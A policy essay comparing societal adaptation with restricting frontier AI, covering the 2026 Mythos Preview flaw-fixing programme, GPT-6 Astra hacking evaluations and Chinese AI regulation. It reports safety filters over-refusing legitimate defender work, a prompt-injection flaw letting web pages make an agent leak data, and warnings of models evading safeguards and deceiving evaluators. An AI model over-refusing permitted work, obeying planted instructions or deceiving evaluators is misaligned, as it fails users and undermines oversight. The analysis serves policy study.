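*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages through which an AI capability leads to damage. Someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy works on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse requests or releasing them gradually. Adaptation takes the spread as given and works on the other three.

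Their main example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs. *Avoidance* makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by making employees' names and contact details hard to find. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff to recognise such emails. *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful theft. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer couldn't trust the stolen files.

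All of these measures work whether the criminal used an American or a Chinese model, and whether or not any law covered its developer. But adaptation requires effort from many organisations that have never seen themselves as involved in AI policy.

Adaptation also tends to be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. They see adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this its *resilience*, and recommend gradual releases partly because these leave more time to adapt. They also expect AI to be harder to adapt to than climate change or smoking, because it changes faster and its part in a given harm is often hard to trace.

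Expert bodies have since taken up the idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added resilience as a fourth main area of research, partly because open models are close behind the leaders and can be tampered with. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a society's resilience part of the decision to release a model. Under this framework, the same open model can be an acceptable risk for a society that checks DNA orders and defends its networks well, and an unacceptable one for a society that does neither. That is sensible for a single country, but published weights become available to every country at once, including the least prepared. A head start long enough for a large American bank may be far too short for a provincial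 hospital in a poor country.

### The case for holding some capabilities back

The case for adaptation is weakest where defence is slow and a single failure could kill a very large number of people. Engineered viruses are the usual example, since a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to restrict AI abilities in such areas for as long as possible, and they think open weights add to the danger.

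Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give a test for when restricting a model is justified. They normally prefer to act later in the chain of events that leads to harm, because restricting a model also prevents good uses. A model that refuses to discuss violence, for instance, can't help a novelist or a literary critic. But they think the case for restriction is strong when the possible harm is especially severe, other measures don't work well enough alone, and the restriction can be targeted.

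Help with engineering a virus probably meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on who holds the model. The provider of a hosted model can refuse suspicious virology questions and still serve everyone else. A developer who publishes weights must either remove the ability for everyone, including legitimate scientists, or give it to everyone. The kind of restriction Anderljung and Hazell prefer is therefore available to the leaders but not to followers who publish weights.

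*How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, a LessWrong post, compares AI with cryptography. The American government had a near-monopoly on advanced encryption for about thirty years, but lost it in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers became cheap enough for small teams to design strong codes and for ordinary people to run them. Most people now think this was good, because encryption protects its users. The author argues that if cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to write, the government would have been right to fight for its monopoly, and its defeat would have been a disaster.

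On this view, what matters most is whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders, and the author fears that AI able to design cheap weapons does. In a comment under the post, the author adds that building up defences will fail once too many people have such a system. But the post also argues that falling costs will spread these abilities by default. It makes a good case both that restriction would be worthwhile and that it would be hard to maintain.

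A temporary restriction has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI ability would create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year once it was widely available. Delaying its spread by six months would avoid a one-time risk of about 1%. Preparations that halved the yearly risk would avoid the same 1% every year. Restriction looks better only if preparation is nearly impossible or the delay can last for many years. A rule that binds only the leader can't make the delay last that long.

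### Resilience or extraordinary measures

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation. They say a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on expected harms instead of demonstrated ones, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

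The export control order against Claude Fable 5 comes close on all three, since officials responded to a weakness rather than an attack, acted against a company and its customers, and needed no new legislation. California's reporting law is at the other end of the scale, because the legislature passed it and it doesn't stop anyone from using anything. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency and auditing among the measures that both camps support, and complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on those.

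The essay calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium and still required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. To make nonproliferation work for AI, in the essay's view, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit access to hosted models. The essay estimates that they would gain a few months at most, and the six to seven months measured in autumn 2026 wouldn't change the argument much.

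Their main evidence is the history of computer security. *Fuzzers* are programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The essay concedes that the early internet was much less secure, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. It also predicts that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI, and proposes paying for the kind of security testing that technology companies already do for themselves.

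The history of fuzzers is encouraging for software whose owners have security teams, but less so for hospitals without them. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that an attacker with good advice from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous supplies now, regardless of what AI models can do.

Their most awkward admission is that resilience requires the government to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, which the United States has been bad at for decades, while a president can restrict a company with one order. They think this explains why restriction is so tempting. It could also be a reason to choose restriction, if the resilience work will never get done.

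The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that preparation and rules on developers compete for the same money and attention. It says export controls and limited releases risk concentrating power in a few companies and agencies while leaving computer systems as vulnerable as before. Özcan and colleagues favor both, using preparation to reinforce the rules rather than replace them. They think the best time to prepare is now, while the threats from open models are still fairly limited.

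### Whom a restriction delays

In practice, the leader chooses who gets its model early, and most defenders have to wait. The argument so far treats the head start as belonging to everyone who might need protection. Commey's model of withheld releases shows when this unequal access matters.

Suppose a company keeps a powerful model to itself. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute good enough for their purpose and find one at a rate λ_S. Ordinary defenders find one at a rate λ_D. Both rates are constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for the attackers, an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for the defenders, about 17 months.

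The next step is to add up how much access each group gets, counting a year of access soon as worth more than a year of access later. With a discount rate ρ, the total for a group with rate λ is

access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This always increases with λ, so restriction gives the attackers more access than the defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and the defenders 1.90, a difference of a little over two months. Someone who had the model from the first day would get 2.86 years.

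Commey shows that λ_S being greater than λ_D is not enough reason for the company to publish the weights. After one year of restriction, there is a 50% chance that a defender still has no substitute and a 39% chance that a sophisticated attacker has none. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more. But it also gives casual attackers, who had little chance of finding a substitute, almost the full benefit of the model.

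Attackers may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication helps attackers slightly more. Commey's baseline also applies a one-off penalty to publication because it is irreversible.

To see how these effects combine, Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

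| Policy | Share of combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions. The share for keeping the model hosted rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. The shares show that faster attackers alone aren't enough to decide between publishing the model and keeping it hosted, but they aren't probabilities and don't show that publishing is usually right.

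### The chance of protecting in time

Early access for selected defenders is the policy closest to what leading American developers do with their most dangerous models, though those developers don't plan to publish the weights afterwards. Suppose the defenders receive the model on day one and complete their protection at a rate μ, and the company releases the model to the public after a period τ. The policy works only if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

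At any time *t*, the probability density of the defenders finishing is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the attackers are still without a substitute is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the first day to the end of the window gives

chance of success = ∫ μ e^(−(μ + λ_S)t) dt from 0 to τ = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would beat the attackers if there were no deadline, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline. This formula comes from Commey's paper and reproduces its example, in which defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

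Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the window is six months (τ = 0.5). If the attackers need a little over a year (λ_S = 0.95), the first factor is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52%. If the attackers need only four months (λ_S = 3), the factors are 0.40 and 0.92, and the chance drops to about 37%. Commey's baseline has slightly faster defenders (μ = 2.5), which would raise the 52% to 60%.

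The table shows what happens if the window or the speed of deployment doubles.

| Attackers' average wait | Six-month window | One-year window | Six-month window, defenders twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over a year | 52% | 64% | 74% |
| Four months | 37% | 40% | 55% |

In both rows, faster defenders help more than a longer window. The extra six months add only three percentage points against the quicker attackers, and even an unlimited window would not raise the chance above 40%. On these numbers, a government that could either hold a model back for longer or help hospitals install patches sooner should help the hospitals. A one-month window, about the length of the voluntary American review, gives roughly a 15% chance against either kind of attacker.

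Some of the model's assumptions probably make these figures too low. The model uses a constant rate, so attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. But followers' models tend to arrive some months after the leader's, and defenders can plan for that. If the attackers in the second row got their substitute after exactly four months, the defenders' chance of success in a six-month window would be 49% instead of 37%.

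Other assumptions make these estimates too high. The calculation leaves out the possibility that patches don't work or that selected defenders leak the model. It also applies only to a typical selected defender. If the selected organisations were a fifth of those at risk, a 52% chance of success for each would protect about a tenth of the total.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently is the one that fits followers worst. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, both groups can get them on the same day. Attackers may still use the model sooner, because defenders have to test a patch and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed. The mathematical model also treats a substitute as either adequate or not. A follower's model may be good enough to find a flaw in a program but unable to carry out a whole attack,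 so the rate λ_S would differ between abilities.

Nobody has measured the quantities needed to estimate what a head start is worth. Commey lists six, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute for the leader's model by any route and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The measured lag between models is a poor estimate of the attackers' time, since an attacker might steal the leader's weights before any follower catches up, or might take months to make use of a model after downloading it. The defenders' time should be easier to find out, because the leader picks who gets early access and can ask them when they finished. A law on leading developers could require the leader to report the answer.

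## How was the head start of 2026 used?

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real trial of a head start. The company announced the model on 7 April but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. Such programmes work only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get an equally capable model.

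### Who got Mythos Preview

The dozen launch partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Security Frontier's *When the Attacker Is an Agent*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had about 50 partners by 22 May and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

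Access within the American government was uneven. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute had the model but CISA did not. CISA helps hospitals, power companies and other civilian operators defend their networks, so it was well placed to warn organisations outside the programme.

### What the partners found

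Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, put the partners' first-month total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, Anthropic had reported 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

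The companies reported these figures themselves, and the October total comes from only 33 organisations. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, because the companies keep the details private until users have had time to install the fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this a big problem and thought there was something fishy about the data (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

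Independent evidence partly supports this account. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had entered in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found one new flaw, of low severity.

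Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance at *exploits*, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Across about 15 benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). If models already on sale could find many of the flaws, the restriction did little to stop attackers from finding them and mainly denied them a much better tool for exploiting what they found.

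### How many flaws got fixed

Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduces it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. By 22 May they had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. Of these, 1,587 were real flaws and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

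By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but 455 were still open, so that average presumably reflects the quicker repairs. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its findings, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed. The May figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). All cover flaws of every severity, and the September and November figures leave out reports that Anthropic later withdrew or marked as duplicates.

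| Date | Days since 7 April | Reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 45 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 8 September | 154 | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November | 209 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a fix rate of less than 1%. That measure is harsh because it counts flaws that had not been reported to maintainers. The ledger also seems to miss some fixes. In September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, and by November VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Even 442 fixes would be only about 9% of the flaws reported.

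Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. If that review took six months, the other 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace. Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers, who then have to check them. The curl maintainers assessed 25 such reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones.

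The partners have also fixed far fewer flaws than they found. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports about 135,000 flaws found and just over 9,300 patches, although one patch can fix several flaws. Organisations that control their own code and have staff to repair it can fix flaws much faster, as Mozilla did. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool Anthropic released that spring, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale.

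A patch helps only the people who install it, and none of these counts shows how many have.

### When did an open model catch up?

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

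That is the shortest reasonable estimate of the head start, because K3 was not really Mythos Preview's equal. K3's one success against Mythos Preview's three is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models shared four successes in 20 attempts, they would split them at least three to one about 58% of the time by chance. But K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and UK AISI and CAISI found K3 far weaker than the American leaders at building exploits.

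A broader measure gives a longer head start. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed leaders of 6–7 months earlier, roughly January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. On Epoch's index, then, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by October, more than six months after its announcement.

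A maintainer who gets a report on the first day and patches it in two weeks would finish within either interval, but Anthropic could not work through its backlog in either. The ledger probably had no more than 202 fixes when K3's weights came out, and by November it had only 15 more.

So far attackers seem to have gained little from the flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using only two of the 442. This is reassuring about the flaws in the catalogue, but it doesn't cover the thousands Anthropic has found and not yet published. Attackers can also cause harm without a Mythos-class model. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

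The unpublished flaws are also becoming easier for others to find. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, though some of the increase may reflect Anthropic's practice of updating it in large batches. Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. From 1 January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update can have longer. The change gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw before users know about it, but it also gives overstretched maintainers two months less to fix it.

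Some followers have begun to take precautions before release too. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If other followers also reduce their models' hacking ability, the next open model to match a leader at hacking may take longer to arrive than the general progress of Chinese models suggests.

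### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August, OpenAI warned that its model Astra might reach this level. It delayed Astra and gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an older model (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)).

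OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. It reserved the full hacking ability for a small group of testers, Axios reported, and ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. In tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself, using tricks meant to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

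Outside testers agree that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is real. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

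UK AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a network with no human defenders. A routing mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Even so, the hardened range is a much harder test than the one Mythos Preview passed in April. If open-weight models stay 6–7 months behind, which is far from certain, one would match September's Astra in March or April 2027, while maintainers are still working through the flaws Mythos Preview found.

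These tests measure attacks, so they can't show how many repairs defenders made with early access to Astra.

### Defenders left outside

Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges, because a request that helps a defender test a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. In the best-known case of this hindering a defender, Hugging Face found American models less useful than GLM-5.2 for analysing July's intrusion, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Analysing an intrusion involves working through attack code and commands, so a safety filter can easily misclassify it as planning one.

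Hugging Face therefore preferred to use a model whose hacking ability was about four months behind that of the leading models. This is one company's account of one incident, and it doesn't show how much delay the restrictions caused. But Axios found in August that the leading models were refusing a large share of many defenders' requests.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes from the episode that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can run and adapt an open model, and few hospitals do.

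In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did at each of the lower levels on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each:

| Access | Attempts the safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
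| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The benchmark consists of multi-stage attacks, so the blocks are intended, but they show that a security team rehearsing an attack on its own network needs Red Team Access. Approval can take a few weeks, and independent researchers can't apply. Approval for Defense Access takes a few days, and it covers the kind of forensic work Hugging Face needed in July. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse, which may put off a company investigating a theft of customer records. GLM-5.2 has no such condition, because anyone can run it on their own machines.

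### What a statute would have added

Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got access to their models, and the American government informally influenced those choices. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout of Mythos, partly because computing power was scarce. The White House then set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release, and less than two weeks later the government issued the order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

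A statute could have required developers to report dangerous abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that executives who saw how the government treated Anthropic might hesitate to report the next one, leaving officials less time to prepare. California already requires large developers to report risks from internal use, but the reports are confidential and go to the state. A federal law could require developers to tell CISA as soon as they find a dangerous ability and guarantee the agency access to the model.

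A law could also make the results easier to judge. Anthropic decides what counts as fixed and when to update its ledger, and its counts of fixes don't agree. If developers had to report how many flaws they had found, passed on and seen repaired, officials could tell whether a longer restriction was providing any protection. Data on when users installed the patches would help too, though software suppliers are better placed than AI companies to report it.

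But a shortage of people to check findings and write patches held up the open-source work, and a reporting law would not have fixed that. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want Congress to provide money and hiring powers, but in July they thought a major AI bill was unlikely in 2026. A badly designed law could have delayed the defenders. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview immediately, and they would have lost part of the head start if a law had required approval before anyone outside the company used it.

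Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider Mythos an easy case because defenders who control important software might have needed only a few weeks. The open-source ledger suggests that this was too optimistic even for software. If a model made it much easier to design a pathogen, governments would need vaccines and other slow preparations that a developer can't provide by giving 50 partners early access. A law would have to fund those preparations before anyone built such a model.

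## Do Chinese developers face comparable obligations?

China has more binding AI rules than the United States, and some apply earlier in a model's life. A company in China must file with the internet regulator before it launches a chatbot for the public, and no American state requires anything as strict. But most of China's rules concern the content that reaches people in China. They hardly address whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and they mostly stop applying when a developer publishes its weights or sells to customers abroad.

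### Filing before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Before launch, a provider must assess the security of its service and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The provider files twice, registering its algorithms with the CAC's central office and the generative AI service with the provincial one, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A company that builds an app on a model with an existing filing only has to register the app locally.

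By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing and 481 apps had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The next notice added 72 services and 49 apps, bringing the totals to 868 and 530, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

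The filing works much like a licence, because the authorities act against services that have not filed. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of 2025, describes a national campaign that year against unfiled models and other misuse of AI. In Shanghai, platforms directed by the local regulator took down more than 2,700 AI agents and 820,000 items of content by June. Local penalties have mostly been for missing filings and unacceptable content.

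The rules cover products that a company offers to the public in China, even if the model runs on the customer's device. In September 2026 the CAC listed three assistants that run on phones, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun (etnet, *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機*, 2026). A Chinese phone maker that builds a public assistant on someone else's open weights would therefore have to file.

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer that only posts weights on Hugging Face or sells access only to foreigners doesn't seem to be offering a service to the Chinese public. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for services hosted in China. He adds that some political censorship is built into the models' weights. Foreign users who download a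 Chinese model therefore get some of the censorship without the protection of China's filing process.

The CAC is also rewriting its older, general rules for internet services. The July 2026 draft adds a section on AI that covers labelling, recommendation algorithms and the response to larger safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). The draft text, in the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), again covers services provided within China, so it probably wouldn't apply to model weights that foreigners download.

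### Labels, emergencies and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, online services in China have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice, such as a watermark, and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. Europe and California have passed similar requirements. China's rule applies to the service, so someone who runs a downloaded model abroad can leave the labels off.

China also requires faster incident reports than the American states do. Under rules the CAC issued in September 2025, most companies that run networks must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial regulator within four hours.

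The incidents covered are different, though. In a separate guide for generative AI services, the standards committee TC260 gives serious violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks as examples of relatively serious incidents. A provider should report such an incident immediately if it happens five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could harm society. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, notes that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

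If an AI agent broke into another company's network, that would probably count as a cybersecurity incident under China's incident rules. But a laboratory that discovered its new model could help design a virus would have nothing to report, because no incident would have occurred yet. The rules also have no equivalent of California's reports on the risks of internal use.

In October 2025 the legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the article requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. The article creates no detailed duties for developers at any stage, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules.

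A general AI law might create such duties. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but there is no official draft. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts of their own. The latest, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). That month, two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, one on the grounds that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

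### Ethics review

On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. The committees must review projects before they go ahead. An organisation can pay an outside centre to do the review, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification.

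These measures cover research, which the EU's AI Act excludes, so they can apply to a model even if its developer later publishes the weights or sells only to foreigners.

It is unclear how much the reviews will achieve. The draft's high-risk list covered systems that merge humans and machines, systems for steering public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making. An AI model that happened to be good at hacking would not obviously be covered. Under the draft, reviewers were to look at things like algorithmic bias, robustness and record-keeping. A company's own committee can do the first review, and two official institutes are still writing the standards that reviewers will use.

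### Agents

Chinese regulators have moved fastest on AI agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. In March 2026 the national emergency response team warned about flaws in OpenClaw, a popular agent program, including that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. AI Safety in China reports that the Ministry of State Security followed with a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

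TC260 then published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It focused mainly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also suggested limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Three agencies then issued the May policy, which told developers to guard against loss of control.

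The mandatory safety standard that regulators are now drafting could go further. Most Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but mandatory ones have legal force, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's July draft would require internet services to meet them. A mandatory standard would therefore turn the May policy's general instructions into requirements inspectors could check. It would most naturally apply to agent products and services in China. The text doesn't exist yet, so it is unclear whether the standard will also apply to a developer that publishes weights for others to build agents with.

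### One model under all of these rules

Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3 and finds that it is unusually good at breaking into networks. An ethics committee should have reviewed the project before it started. Before Moonshot puts the model into its Chinese app, it must assess the service's security and complete the filing. The app must label what it generates, and Moonshot must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

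If Moonshot then posts the weights on Hugging Face, none of these rules requires it to measure the model's hacking ability, tell officials what it found or delay the release. The filing rules don't apply to access it sells to American subscribers. The export controls China introduced in October 2026 are separate and don't set safety duties.

Webster says Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. One of his explanations is that Chinese developers lag behind American ones, who will probably encounter any new kind of danger first. Chinese officials may therefore think they would have time to block the next open release. That would work only if the American developers' problems became public and Chinese officials acted within a few months.

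### Voluntary commitments

Chinese authorities discuss catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding documents. TC260, which works under the CAC, publishes one of these, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0 appeared in 2024. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. The 2025 version acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei, among others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that it may serve as a technical reference and a basis for future policy.

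Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the September 2026 version warns of models obtaining permissions or outside resources without authorisation, getting round safeguards, deceiving evaluators and hiding their abilities. Western safety researchers are concerned about the same risks. But the framework attaches no mandatory duties to a model's capabilities, according to the American research firm SemiAnalysis (quoted in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out more binding law.

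Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resembled the ones developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Signatories renewed and slightly expanded the Chinese commitments in July 2025, but DeepSeek was absent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. One of those companies, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), still had no safety framework in the summer of 2026, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to publish one.

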